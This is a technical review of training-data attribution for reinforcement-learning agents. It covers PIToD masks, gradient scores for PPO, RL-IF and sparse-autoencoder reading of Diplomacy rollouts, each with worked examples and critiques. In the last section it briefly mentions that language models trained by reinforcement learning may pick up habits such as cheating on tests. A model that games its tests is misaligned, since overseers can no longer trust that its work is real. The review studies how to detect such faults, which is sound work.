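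Kobayashi and colleagues used this method to estimate the influence of 10,000 training texts on one prediction in 35 seconds, while an older method took 10 minutes. But the masks can make the network less accurate. On one image task, accuracy fell from 92.0 to 86.2 per cent, and adding ordinary dropout brought it back to 91.3. The researchers also had to leave the early layers unmasked to keep training stable, so every sample still affected those layers.

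They checked the scores by retraining. After training a language model on film reviews, they found the 1 per cent of reviews that most harmed its predictions about electronics reviews. New models trained without those reviews reached 78.3 per cent accuracy on electronics, compared with 77.0 per cent for models trained on all the reviews and 76.8 per cent for models trained without a random 1 per cent. Liu, Lin and Jaggi (2021), in *Understanding Memorization from the Perspective of Optimization via Efficient Influence Estimation*, used the masks to estimate influence after giving 20,000 images of handwritten digits random labels. These images generally got higher influence scores than correctly labelled ones.

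### How PIToD trains an agent

PIToD applies the same idea to soft actor-critic, an off-policy method that trains a policy network and two value networks. Hiraoka, Onishi and Tsuruoka (2023) described an earlier version in *Which Experiences Are Influential for Your Agent?*, but withdrew that paper after finding an error that affected its main results. The current version works like this:

1. The agent acts with its full policy network. The software stores each experience with a group number, and 5,000 consecutive experiences share a group and a mask.
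2. When training draws an experience, the software applies its mask to the policy and value networks, including the copies of the value networks that supply the learning target.
3. The update changes only the parameters that the mask leaves on.
4. To estimate a group's influence on the return, the software flips the group's mask, runs the resulting policy, and subtracts the full policy's return.

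Hiraoka and colleagues grouped experiences because a single experience had a negligible effect. They also found that masking individual parameters made the agent learn badly, so they built each policy and value network from 20 small networks. Each mask switches off about half of them.

### Two experiences and four units

A small example shows how the masks work and where they fail to isolate an experience's influence. Suppose a value network has four units, all starting at 0, and its output is the average of the active units. Two experiences record the same action in the same state, and both end the episode. Experience A has a reward of −100 because of a sensor fault, and experience B has the correct reward of 10. Each update shifts the active units equally until their average matches the reward.

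| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's mask | on | on | off | off |
| Values after training on A | −100 | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| B's mask | on | off | on | off |
| Values after training on B | −40 | −100 | 60 | 0 |
| A's flipped mask | off | off | on | on |
| B's flipped mask | off | on | off | on |

The full network now gives −20. A's flipped mask gives 30, the average of units 3 and 4, so PIToD would estimate that removing A raises the value by 50. Training on B alone would have left the full network at 5, so the estimate has the right sign but is twice the true rise of 25.

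The error comes from unit 1, which trains on both experiences. A had pulled unit 1 down to −100, so B's update pushed units 1 and 3 up by 60 instead of 10. Unit 3 never trained on A, but A still affected it through B. Replay makes this worse because training draws both experiences repeatedly. If the two updates kept alternating, the output with A's flipped mask would rise towards 40. B's estimate is exact because there were no later updates for B to distort, and removing B lowers the value by 30.

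### The assumption behind the guarantee

Hiraoka and colleagues proved that an experience's gradients do not affect the network when that experience's flipped mask is applied, but the proof needs two assumptions. The first is that training on an experience does not change the masked parameters, which is true by design. The second is that the half of the network that trains on an experience depends almost entirely on that experience.

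The second assumption fails even with two experiences, because B's half includes a unit that A has changed. It is much less accurate in a real run. The Humanoid run of 1.5 million steps produces 300 groups, and each of the 20 small networks trains on about 150 of them.

Masks can also resemble one another. Two random masks agree at half their positions on average, and switching off half the units keeps that average as low as possible. But with only 20 positions, some pairs agree far more. Among 300 groups, each has about six others whose masks match its own in at least 15 positions, so flipping its mask also removes much of what the agent learned from those groups. However, Hiraoka and colleagues found almost no correlation between different groups' influences on return from early in training onward.

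### Tests of the estimates

The main accuracy test used self-influence, which is an experience's effect on how well the agent handles that same experience. Training on an experience should reduce its TD error, so flipping its mask should increase the error. This happened for over 90 per cent of experiences. For the policy, flipping the mask should lower the estimated value of the action the policy chooses in the experience's state. It did so for over 70 to 90 per cent of experiences, depending on the task.

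This is a weak check because the expected sign is the same for every experience, so a method that always gave that sign without using the data would score 100 per cent. The test also doesn't measure the size of the effect, so the estimate for A would pass. Engineers usually want to know how an experience affects the return, which self-influence does not measure.

A stronger test would retrain the agent without some of the groups and compare the measured effects with the estimates. *RL-IF* includes a similar comparison for an on-policy method. Such a test takes many runs if the effects are small. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), a small supervised network gave almost the same spread of results no matter which single example was left out. Predicted and measured average effects agreed closely only after retraining with hundreds of random seeds.

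The speed result is more convincing. PIToD took about 39 hours on Humanoid, against an estimated 462 days for leave-one-out, even with only one retraining per group of 5,000 experiences. However, the 39 hours cover only the less demanding self-influence measurements. Measuring effects on return also requires running the agent with each flipped mask, which took up to three million extra environment steps, twice as many as the Humanoid training run.

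### A planted fault

Hiraoka and colleagues also planted a fault in eight other simulated control tasks. Halfway through training, the agent received 5,000 experiences whose rewards had the wrong sign and were 100 times too large. These experiences strongly influenced value learning in seven of the eight tasks, so an engineer looking for unusually influential groups would probably have found them.

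Hiraoka and colleagues also scored each group by its effect on value error, the relative gap between the estimated values and the returns the agent gets. By that measure, the planted experiences looked helpful and other groups looked harmful, so a search for harmful groups could have missed the planted ones. Hiraoka and colleagues suggest that the planted experiences interfered with learning from the others. The choice of attribution target therefore matters a great deal, and a harmful score does not by itself mean that a group contains faulty records.

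The planted fault was also easy to isolate, because it came all at once and was the same size as a mask group. A wrong end-of-episode flag on one record in 200 would put about 25 faulty records in every group, and no single mask would remove all of them. The engineer could give each suspicious kind of record its own mask, such as records from episodes that reach the time limit, but would have to think of this before training.

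### Masking out the most harmful group

In the repair experiments, Hiraoka and colleagues regularly measured the return with each group's flipped mask and picked the mask that raised it most. They call this deleting the group's influence, although the records stay in the buffer. In the two worst of ten Hopper trials, the return rose from about 1,000 to over 3,000. It also rose in Walker2d, another simulated walking robot.

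They repaired value networks in the same way, choosing the mask that most reduced the value error. In the two Humanoid trials with the largest errors, this cut the error late in training from about 30 to about 20.

Some of this improvement may come from luck rather than from the experiences in the chosen group, because picking the best of many noisy measurements favours lucky ones. If 100 masks all had a true return of 1,000 and the measurements had a standard deviation of 200, the highest measurement would average about 1,500. Running the chosen policy again on new episodes would remove this error.

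Noise of that size could not explain a return of over 3,000, but the choice of networks might. Each flipped mask selects a different set of about ten small networks, and some sets may work better than the full 20. An engineer could check this by trying the same number of random masks that belong to no group. If the best of those raised the return just as much, the repair would not be evidence about the data. Hiraoka and colleagues report no such comparison.

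Kobayashi and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing each flipped half with the half trained on the sample, so both had about the same number of units. They noted that a full network and a half network differ in what they can represent.

### Falls and old experiences

Some of the experiences that lowered Hopper's return showed the robot stumbling or falling, and in a variant of the method on Humanoid, some showed wobbly movements. These are examples from videos, not counts, and a group of 5,000 experiences contains much besides falls. They don't show that an engineer should delete falls from the buffer. After Irfan and colleagues removed the bad experiences from their driving agent's log, the agent never reached the goal on the full task.

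The experiences that made value estimates worse tended to be old, most clearly in Humanoid. One likely reason is that training draws old experiences more often. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, this happens when a buffer fills gradually. With Hiraoka and colleagues' settings, the agent makes four updates per environment step, each using 256 experiences, and the buffer keeps every experience. Over 1.5 million steps, training would draw each of the first 5,000 experiences about 5,800 times, but an experience from the middle of the run only about 710 times. Those first 5,000 come from random actions, so the agent trains most on some of its least skilful behaviour.

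This fits earlier work on primacy bias, which *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines as "a tendency to overfit initial experiences that damages the rest of the learning process". In one of its experiments, training too much on the very first experiences did lasting damage to the agent. In another, a damaged agent collected data that was good enough to learn from, but could not learn from it. An engineer who found only good recent records in such a buffer would therefore also need to check the network. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) describes primacy bias as especially serious when an agent makes many updates per step.

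Researchers disagree about how much harm early data does. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of why networks lose the ability to learn, reports that recent work focuses less on early overfitting and more on causes that researchers can measure in the network, such as units that stop responding and weights that grow too large. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined agents with noisy observations, also at four updates per step. Overfitting to early samples tended to reduce performance only gradually, while unstable value estimates were catastrophic.

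Periodic resets, a common treatment for primacy bias, return some or all of the network's weights to random values but keep the buffer, so the network can relearn from all the data collected. Hiraoka and colleagues tried PIToD on an agent that reset its networks every 100,000 steps, and choosing the best flipped mask still raised the return in every environment. Either some groups were harmful for reasons other than entering training early, or the gain came partly from choosing among many masks.

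### When an engineer could use it

The masks must be in place from the start of training, so PIToD can't diagnose an agent already trained without them. Retraining with masks produces a different agent, which may not have the same fault. Hiraoka and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that switching off half the network often makes learning worse even with their design changes.

PIToD also treats each experience as a whole. Irfan and colleagues point out that their exact replay can remove a penalty and keep the rest of the experience, which a mask cannot do. Rege classes PIToD as a method that holds the buffer fixed. The half of the network that never trained on an experience still learns from the data the full agent collected because of it, so the estimate leaves out the sampling effect.

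## Scoring on-policy training records by their gradients

PIToD works on replay buffers. PPO keeps its records for only one round, so they have to be scored during that round or from a saved copy. The usual approach is to compare gradients. A gradient lists, for each of the network's parameters, how a small change in that parameter would affect some chosen quantity. If a record's update moves the parameters in a direction that makes an action more likely, the record contributed to that action.

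### TracIn

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced this kind of score for supervised learning and called it TracIn. Let w be the network's parameters, z a training example, and z′ the test case whose prediction the engineer wants to explain. One step of gradient descent on z changes the parameters to

w′ = w − η ∇ℓ(w, z)

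where ℓ is the loss and η the step size. If the step is small, the loss on z′ changes by roughly its own gradient times the change in the parameters. The fall in that loss is therefore

ℓ(w, z′) − ℓ(w′, z′) ≈ η ∇ℓ(w, z′) · ∇ℓ(w, z)

The dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding the results. TracIn sums these terms over every update that used z. If each update uses a batch of b examples, each example gets 1/b of the product.

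Suppose a network has one parameter, w = 0, and a loss of ½(w − y)². The target y is 1 for the training example and 2 for the test case, so the gradients are −1 and −2. With a step size of 0.1, the predicted fall in the test loss is 0.2 and the true fall is 0.195. With a step size of 1, the predicted fall is 2 and the true fall is 1.5.

Garima and colleagues checked the approximation on a small network that reads handwritten digits. Across single updates, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.978. However, they had lowered the learning rate to reduce noise, which also makes the approximation more accurate.

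Computing the terms at every update requires repeating the whole training run, so the practical version computes them only at a few saved checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that this may make the estimates less accurate. The choice of checkpoints also affects which errors are found. Garima and colleagues mislabelled 10 per cent of a set of small photographs and ranked every photograph by its influence on its own loss. Using an early checkpoint put more of the mislabelled deer and frogs near the top, and using a later one put more of the mislabelled trucks there, probably because the network learned these classes at different times. When they combined several checkpoints, the first fifth of the ranking contained over 80 per cent of the wrong labels. Two older methods put less than half of them in the first fifth.

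Leave-one-out influence misses faults that many records have in common. TracIn, which does not estimate leave-one-out influence, gives each of those records part of their joint effect. It is therefore better suited to such faults, provided the engineer measures the effect on the right thing.

### Scoring the records in a rollout buffer

Hu and colleagues adapted TracIn to PPO. Within each round, PPO trains on a fixed buffer of records, so they score each record only for its effect on that round's updates. In their game and robot experiments, a round had 2,048 records, and PPO went through them ten times in batches of 64. This gave 320 updates per round, with each record used in ten of them.

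A record here consists of the state, the action, the reward, the log-probability that the policy gave the action, the value estimate and the advantage estimate Â. The engineer chooses between two attribution targets:

- **Action:** f(θ) = log π(a | s), the log-probability of one action in one state, where θ stands for the policy's parameters.
- **Return:** f(θ) = the average of log π(a | s) × Â over a set of reference records.

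The second target is a stand-in for the expected return. The return itself varies too much from episode to episode, and there is no fixed test set to measure it on because the states an agent meets depend on its policy. The stand-in rises when the policy makes better-than-average actions more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely. Hu and colleagues use the rollout buffer itself for the reference records, so they don't need to collect more data.

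The score of record i is

Iᵢ = Σ ∇f(θ) · ∇L(θ, zᵢ)

where L is PPO's objective for that record and the sum covers the updates that used it. PPO maximises L, so a positive score means that training on the record raised the target, and a negative score means that it lowered the target. With return as the target, negative therefore means harmful. This is the opposite of the leave-one-out definition used for replay buffers, where a negative influence on return means that the record helped.

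PPO's clipping rule also affects the score. In these experiments, once an action with a positive advantage becomes more than 1.2 times as likely as at the start of the round, its record has a gradient of zero and stops adding to the score. A faster version of the score computes every gradient at the checkpoint that starts the round instead of following the updates. It took between 0.1 and 0.25 seconds per round, while PPO's own updates took two to five seconds.

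### A worked example with two kinds of record

Suppose a policy has one parameter and chooses left or right, each with probability 0.5. The gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for right and −0.5 for left. At the start of a round, a record's PPO gradient is its advantage times the log-probability gradient for its action.

- Record A went right and has a correct advantage of +2, so its gradient is 2 × 0.5 = 1.0.
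- Record B went left, which was a poor choice, but has a wrong advantage of +3. Its gradient is 3 × (−0.5) = −1.5.

The gradient of the return target is the average over the buffer, and each record's score is that average times its own gradient.

| Buffer | Gradient of the return target | Score of each A | Score of B | Flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three As and one B | (3 × 1.0 − 1.5) / 4 = 0.375 | 0.375 | −0.5625 | B |
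| One A and one B | (1.0 − 1.5) / 2 = −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.375 | A |

The method flags the faulty record, B, in the first buffer but the correct record, A, in the second, although neither record has changed. The second buffer has only one A to balance B, and B's advantage is larger, so B determines the direction in which the return seems to improve.

The target is built from the same buffer that it is used to score. At the start of a round, the scores of all the records therefore add up to the number of records times the squared length of the average gradient, which is never negative. This means the method can find records that disagree with the rest of the buffer, but it can't detect a systematic error that makes the whole buffer misleading. If the reward code mistakenly rewards left instead of right, most records will favour left, and the few that still favour right will get negative scores.

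Hu and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue that individual advantages may be wrong but that the average over the buffer is fairly robust, as long as PPO is making progress. To test this, they removed the records with negative scores, repeated the round from the same checkpoint, and compared the returns. The return usually rose, whereas removing a similar number of random records usually lowered it. The exception was round 9 of Highway, a driving task, where ordinary PPO was getting worse and removing the records with negative scores lowered the return. These results support their argument for scattered errors in the advantages, but they don't address a wrong reward, because the returns in the test come from the same reward code and would rise as the agent learned the wrong behaviour.

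An engineer who suspects that the reward is wrong needs reference records from outside the buffer, for example a few dozen whose rewards a person has checked. If the target's gradient computed from the checked records is 1.0, A scores 1.0 and B scores −1.5 in both buffers.

The action target avoids the problem differently. When the action to explain is "right", the target's gradient is 0.5, so A scores 0.5 and B scores −0.75 whatever else the buffer contains. These scores show which records made the action more likely, and the engineer decides whether that was good. An engineer who has already seen the agent do something wrong is safer starting with the action target.

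### What the harmful records had in common

Harmful records were very consistently linked to wrong advantages in FrozenLake, the grid game with holes in the ice. Hu and colleagues looked at the 100 records with the lowest return scores in rounds 2, 5 and 10. In all three rounds, these included moves away from the goal with a positive advantage and moves towards it with a negative one. In MiniGrid, where the agent sees only nearby squares, low-scoring records showed the agent drifting away from the goal with a positive advantage.

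To measure this, they compared each advantage in FrozenLake with a better estimate, the average return observed after taking the same action in the same state. Among the most harmful records, advantages with the wrong sign often had large errors. A wrong sign with a small error would do little damage, because the advantage would also be small, and its size sets the size of the update.

They then multiplied the two estimates for each record. The product is positive when the signs agree and negative when they differ. When the records were ranked from most helpful to most harmful, the product fell steeply as the rank number rose, so the most harmful records had the most negative products. The paper's text reports a negative correlation between influence and the product, but its plot shows a negative correlation between rank and the product, which means that the product rises with influence.

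A wrong advantage apparently doesn't fully explain why a record is harmful. When Hu and colleagues discarded records only for having a badly wrong advantage, FrozenLake agents learned about as fast as when records were discarded by influence, but MiniGrid agents learned worse than with plain PPO. One explanation is that the MiniGrid agent rarely returned to exactly the same view, so the estimates used to identify wrong advantages were poor. Another is that the gradients contain information that the advantage doesn't, such as how much a record's update affects other states.

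The comparison also can't reveal errors in the recorded rewards, and neither can the return target. The better estimates average those rewards, so if the rewards are wrong, both estimates will be wrong in the same direction and their signs will agree.

### How a behaviour forms

With the action target, an engineer can follow one behaviour through a training run. Hu and colleagues did this in Highway, where the agent earns reward for speed and loses it for collisions. The behaviour was choosing "slower" when close behind another car, and its probability rose steadily during training. The records with the highest scores changed in character as the run went on:

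1. At first, they were records of "slower" with a positive advantage, or of other actions with a negative advantage, in almost any state. The agent was learning that slowing down was good in general.
2. Later, the top records still had this pattern, but they came mostly from situations like the one in question, with a car close ahead.
3. Near the end of training, most scores were close to zero and noise decided the ranking, so the top records had no clear theme.

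They measured the change with a quantity called roughness, which is low when similar records have similar scores:

roughness = Σ wᵢⱼ (Iᵢ − Iⱼ)² / Σ wᵢⱼ

The weight wᵢⱼ is larger for pairs of records that the fully trained network represents similarly, and the scores are scaled so that the largest is 1. Two similar records have a roughness of 0.01 if their scores are 1 and 0.9, and 0.81 if their scores are 1 and 0.1. In Highway, roughness was high in the first phase, dropped sharply in the second and stayed low in the third. Roughness followed the same three phases in Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a jointed arm.

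Hu and colleagues studied only two behaviours in two simple tasks, and both grew steadily more likely, so the phases may not hold generally. But they affect how an engineer should read the scores. A record from an early round may rank highly just because it has the right action and a large advantage, in which case its state explains little. The top records from the middle of a run are more likely to show which situations the agent learned to slow down from, and those from the final rounds may be arbitrary. Gradient scores can also mislead in language models. Nautiyal found that they identified which training steps had changed the model but not which answers carried the new habit.

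### Following a record's effect into later rounds

A score that covers one round leaves out what happens afterwards. Later updates can undo or add to a record's effect, and the changed policy collects different data. *RL-IF*, published in October 2026 by a group that includes several of Hu's co-authors, estimates both effects without retraining.

It starts from the leave-one-out question of how much the attribution target would have changed by the end if PPO had skipped one record in one update and then carried on as usual, collecting new data with the changed policy. The target is the stand-in for return with its sign reversed, so a negative change means that removing the record should raise the return. Negative values therefore indicate harmful records, as in the method for a single round.

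Leaving record z out of an update shifts the parameters by

Δ = (η / b) ∇ℓ(θ, z)

compared with the original run. Here ℓ is PPO's loss and b is the batch size. Every later update changes this shift:

new Δ = A Δ + B Δ₀

with

A = I − (η / b) H

B = −(η / b) Σ ∇ℓ(θ, x) ∇log P(x)ᵀ

Δ₀ is the shift at the start of the current round, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a shift unchanged. H is the sum of the second derivatives of the loss over the batch. P(x) is the probability of collecting record x, and the sum in B is over the records in the batch. The final score is the final shift multiplied by the gradient of the target at the end of training.

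The term with A is the optimisation effect. Later updates pull the parameters back in directions where the loss curves upwards steeply, so the shift fades there, but it lasts in directions where the loss is flat. The term with B is the sampling effect, which comes from the different data that the shifted policy collects. B is zero in the record's own round because PPO has already collected that round's data.

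The optimisation effect alone can reverse the sign of a score. Suppose training on a record changes two parameters, and the first change lowers the return by 3 while the second raises it by 2. The total is −1, so the record looks harmful. If every later update removes a fifth of what remains of the first change and leaves the second alone, the total is −3 × 0.64 + 2 = +0.08 after two updates and about +1.7 after ten.

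*RL-IF* reports cases like this in LunarLander, where the agent must land a spacecraft gently. Two records that helped stabilise the craft looked harmful over a short horizon but improved the agent's behaviour in the long run. Scores from a single round also tended to overrate records from late in an episode. An engineer who deletes records based on such scores may therefore remove useful ones. This is a concern for IIF, a filter that Hu and colleagues built on their scores, and is why *RL-IF* proposes its own filter, RINSE.

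Computing the shift for each record separately would take far too long, so the software goes through the updates backwards. It starts with the gradient of the target at the end of the run and applies A and B in reverse at each earlier update. The score of any record in that update is then a single dot product. One backward pass scores all the records, but it needs the parameters and batch from every update, so the engineer has to save these or be able to reproduce them exactly. On four simulated robot tasks, a version that left out the sampling effect took 14 to 16 seconds per round, while the training itself took 17 to 27 seconds.

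RL-IF also computes the return target differently, using new records collected by the final policy and advantages from the final value network. In the example with one A and one B, a final policy that had learned to prefer right would probably provide a better target than the original buffer. But the new records get their rewards from the same code as the training data, so a wrong reward would still go unnoticed.

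### How accurate these scores are

Because single records have small effects, *RL-IF* tested the scores on groups. For two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, the researchers trained PPO for two rounds and drew 100 random groups of 4,096 samples. They removed each group and retrained 32 times with newly collected data, for a total of 3,200 retrainings per set of scores. They then compared the groups' summed scores with the measured changes in the target by rank correlation, where 1 means the two orders match exactly.

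| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| TracIn | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| RL-IF, optimisation effect only | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| RL-IF, both effects | 0.19 | 0.22 |

RL-IF did better than TracIn on both tasks, and TracIn's result on Ant could not be distinguished from chance. But correlations of about 0.2 are low, and would account for only about 4 or 5 per cent of the variation in the groups' ranks. Part of the shortfall may come from noise that remains in the measured effects even after 32 retrainings, which would limit the score of even a perfect method. Part may come from the optimiser, because RL-IF's formulas assume plain gradient descent, while the paper's settings for these two robots use Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter. With correlations this low, an engineer shouldn't treat a single record's score as a measurement of its effect.

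The sampling effect made no visible difference in this test. *RL-IF* also proves that it stays small under certain conditions, including a step size that shrinks in later rounds. The gap after H rounds, divided by an upper limit on the optimisation effect, is at most e^α H^α − 1, where α grows with the step size and with how strongly the data depends on the policy. Over five rounds, this bound is 0.30 if α is 0.1, but 12.6 if α is 1, too large to be a useful guarantee.

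The experiment also doesn't rule out a large sampling effect. RL-IF's estimate of that effect added nothing on the two robots, but in practice the estimate replaces the probability of collecting a record with the probability of its action in its state, which leaves out the earlier actions that brought the agent to that state. If a record teaches a robot to stay upright, much of its effect on later data comes from the robot reaching states it would otherwise never have seen, and the estimate mostly misses this.

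In FrozenLake the sampling effect did seem to matter. The researchers measured the effects of individual records over two rounds, using 256 retrainings. The correlation was 0.69 when the estimate included both effects, 0.46 with the optimisation effect alone and 0.54 for TracIn. The last two figures have standard errors of about 0.16, so the order of the three methods is uncertain. A larger sampling effect is still plausible, because FrozenLake's learning rate was 50 times higher than on the robots and its loss was much flatter, so later updates did less to pull the parameters back.

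### When replaying the data gives the right answer

Rege's theory of attribution in adaptive learning, from April 2026, explains when an engineer can ignore the sampling effect. It compares the effect of reducing a record's weight under replay, which keeps the log fixed, and under intervention, in which the changed agent goes on to collect its own data. For a small change in weight, Rege proves that

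influence under intervention = average influence under replay + Σ (change in a future's probability × final result in that future)

where a future is one possible sequence of later data. The second term is the sampling effect.

Replay is exact, on average over the possible futures, when later data doesn't depend on the agent, as with an offline log or the remaining updates in a PPO round. A score for the policy at the end of the round therefore leaves out no sampling effect, and its errors come from TracIn's approximations. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their score has no clear leave-one-out meaning, partly because of these approximations and partly because it stops at the end of the round.

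Replay can be badly wrong once the agent collects more data. Rege's example with two options shows how. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.25 of going right. It goes right, receives a reward of 1, and the update raises the probability to 0.5. It then makes one more choice and one more update. Right always pays 1, while left pays 1 in 95 per cent of cases and otherwise nothing. After a reward, the update moves the log-odds towards the chosen option by the step size divided by that option's probability. With a step size of 2 for the second update, the final probability of going right is:

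| Second choice | With the first update | Without the first update |
|---|---|---|
| Right, reward 1 | 0.982 | 0.999 |
| Left, reward 1 | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| Left, reward 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

The first record was very helpful because it led the agent to try the better option again, but replay makes it look slightly harmful. In the first two rows, which cover nearly all cases, the agent ends up slightly more likely to go right without the first update, because a reward for an unlikely option causes a larger update. If the second choices keep the original agent's frequencies, the average final probability of going right is 0.51 with the first update and 0.52 without it. However, an agent without that update would have gone right only a quarter of the time on its second choice. When it makes that choice itself, its average final probability of going right is 0.28.

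A step size of 2 is far larger than the learning rates in the PPO experiments. Rege also proves that the gap between replay and intervention shrinks at least as fast as the square of the step size, if the step size is small enough and the policy never gets close to certainty about its actions. This fits the small sampling effect on the robots, which were trained with a learning rate of 0.0001, though the theorem concerns a simple two-option task and not a neural network.

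Rege defines an intermediate method between replay and full intervention, in which the changed agent affects the data for a limited number of rounds and the data is fixed after that. The error is exactly the sum of the sampling effects from the rounds left out. If each round contributed half as much as the one before, including three rounds would leave out an eighth of the total. Rege places the local scores of Hu and colleagues at the end of this range with the fewest rounds.

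Reweighting the log by its action probabilities avoids collecting new data, but it becomes unreliable over long sequences. If a changed policy is 5 per cent more likely to take each of 100 logged actions, that sequence gets a weight of about 131, and a few such sequences can dominate the estimate. Reweighting also fails if the agent affects the data in some unknown way other than through its actions, for example if the training software chooses harder levels as the agent improves, by an unrecorded rule.

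## Reading language-model rollouts in bulk

Gradient scores need an attribution target, so an engineer has to know what to explain before computing them. When a language model trains by reinforcement learning, the engineer often doesn't know. Each rollout is a long piece of text, and the fault may be a habit that looks harmless in any one answer, such as a favourite word or a way of cheating on tests. Checks for missing numbers and impossible values won't find such a habit.

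People can read text, unlike pixels and joint angles, but there is too much of it to read in full. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied 6,400 rollouts from language models playing the board game Diplomacy. Each had about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and would take a person roughly two and a half hours to read, so reading them all would take about eight years of full-time work. Engineers therefore have other language models do most of the reading, then check selected passages themselves.

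### Labelling text with a sparse autoencoder

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations, and single numbers in the list seldom have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that converts this list into a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild the original:

a = σ(W x + b)

x̂ = W′ a + b′

Here x is the list of activations, a is the longer list and x̂ is the rebuilt version. W, W′, b and b′ are learned, and σ typically sets negative values to zero. Training brings x̂ close to x while keeping most entries of a at zero. Many of these entries, called features, then each respond to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of dogs. To label a feature, the software shows a language model some phrases that activate it and some that don't, and asks how the two groups differ.

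Researchers usually train an SAE on the model they want to understand, but in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Jiang, Sun and colleagues used one to describe data. They passed each document through a "reader" model, which need not be the model that wrote it, and recorded each feature's highest activation. If a feature for dogs has activations of 0, 0.2, 3.1 and 0 on a document's four tokens, the recorded value is 3.1. Their SAE had 65,536 features, so a single pass checked a document for tens of thousands of properties that nobody had to list in advance.

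Subtracting the share of documents containing each feature in one set from the share in the other showed how the two sets differed. Directly asking a language model for the differences cost two to eight times as much, partly because the model had to process the documents again for every new comparison.

The features can also reveal unexpected links within one set of documents. Jiang and colleagues measured how strongly features i and j go together with

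NPMI = log [ p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j)) ] / −log p(i, j)

where p(i) is the share of documents with feature i and p(i, j) is the share with both. Suppose 10 documents in 1,000 are in Croatian and all 10 contain emojis. If no other document contains emojis, the score is 1. If 90 others do, it is 0.5, and if the two features were independent it would be 0. To skip obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", they kept only pairs whose labels had different meanings.

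To test the SAE method, the researchers added ten texts with deliberately paired features, such as Croatian and many emojis, to 990 ordinary texts. The method found the pairings. A language model given the same texts found them only some of the time, and its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the order. They then searched the training data of Tulu-3, a language model, and found that mathematics prompts in a special format were associated with the phrase "I hope it is correct". The trained model had learned to use the phrase in response to that format.

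The labels are only approximate. On two collections with known differences, the top five features scored 0.75 and 0.8 out of 1 for matching those differences. A sensible-sounding label is also weak evidence that a feature means anything. Yan and colleagues cite work in which randomised networks did about as well as trained ones on automatic tests of their labels.

### Finding what changed in the Diplomacy runs

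In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory, negotiate and often betray one another. Yan and colleagues trained a language model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, to play it with GRPO. The model sent messages to the other players and called software tools to submit orders, keep a diary and end each phase of the game. Its reward included:

- 1 for each supply centre (a territory that counts towards winning) it gained, and −1 for each it lost
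- 0.2 for each centre above its starting number
- 0.02 for each message during movement phases
- −0.1 for each badly formed tool call.

The experiment consisted of two runs of 25 training steps, with eight groups of 16 rollouts per step. The model improved in one run but not in the other. The training cost about $30,000, so there was only one run of each kind.

They did not examine the trained model's internals at all. Their SAE method worked on the text, mainly on 900 rollouts sampled evenly across the successful run:

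1. Cut each rollout into overlapping spans of 1,024 tokens, pass them through a reader model, Gemma 3, and record up to 100 of the most active features for each token.
2. Keep only the text that the agent wrote, leaving out the instructions, game updates and tool responses.
3. Reduce each feature to one number per rollout: whether it occurred, its maximum, its average or its total.
4. Measure how that number correlates with the training step.
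5. Ask a language model to explain the features with the strongest correlations, and discard those that reveal little about the agent's behaviour.
6. Ask it to group similar features into a hypothesis about what changed, such as "the agent increasingly issues ultimatums".

If a feature's total is 2, 5, 4, 9 and 12 over five training steps, its rank correlation with the step number is 0.9. If step 3 of the procedure records only whether a feature occurred in each rollout, a habit that occurs in every rollout gets the same score throughout training, even if it becomes ten times as common. The total would show the increase, but it would also rise if the agent wrote more. About 60 per cent of features were positively correlated with training step, and longer output might be part of the reason.

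Grouping features helps because single features are often too narrow to be informative. One group, called Napoleon, combined four features, including one for words about empire and one for royal titles. Those two rose sharply at step 13, and separate keyword counts confirmed the trend.

In the second method, one language model summarized each rollout in about 10,000 tokens, then condensed the 36 summaries from each step to about 10,000 tokens in total. A stronger model read the step summaries and proposed hypotheses. Summarizing cut each step's roughly 1.8 million tokens of play to about 10,000, so small verbal habits were likely to be lost.

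The summaries pointed to broad changes, such as more aggressive diplomacy, more attacks on Germany and fewer tool errors. The SAE found local habits, including imperial role-play, formal treaty language, switches into other languages and garbled text. A summary can connect a promise with its betrayal many turns later, which is impossible for an SAE reader that sees 1,024 tokens at a time.

The comparison may not be entirely fair, though. The paper counts 50 step summaries, which would cover both runs, while most of the SAE hypotheses came from the successful run alone.

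### Appealing hypotheses that did not help

Yan and colleagues tested whether each hypothesis helped a language model tell which of two excerpts came from later in training. Each excerpt was 250 tokens long, with one taken from the first five training steps and the other from the last five. The model answered once without the hypothesis and once with it. The researchers also asked three developers of the Diplomacy environment to rate hypotheses without knowing which method had produced them. Another 32 volunteers did the same task as the model.

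| Source of hypothesis | Passed the automated test | Developers: worth exploring (0 to 1) | Developers: clear enough to apply (0 to 1) | Raised volunteers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped SAE features | 26 of 29 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 7 of 12 |
| Single SAE features | 9 of 20 | 0.63 | 0.72 | Not tested |
| Summaries | 3 of 14 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 1 of 6 |

The developers liked the summary hypotheses best, but these did worst in both tests, so an engineer who chose hypotheses by how convincing they sounded would have chosen poor ones.

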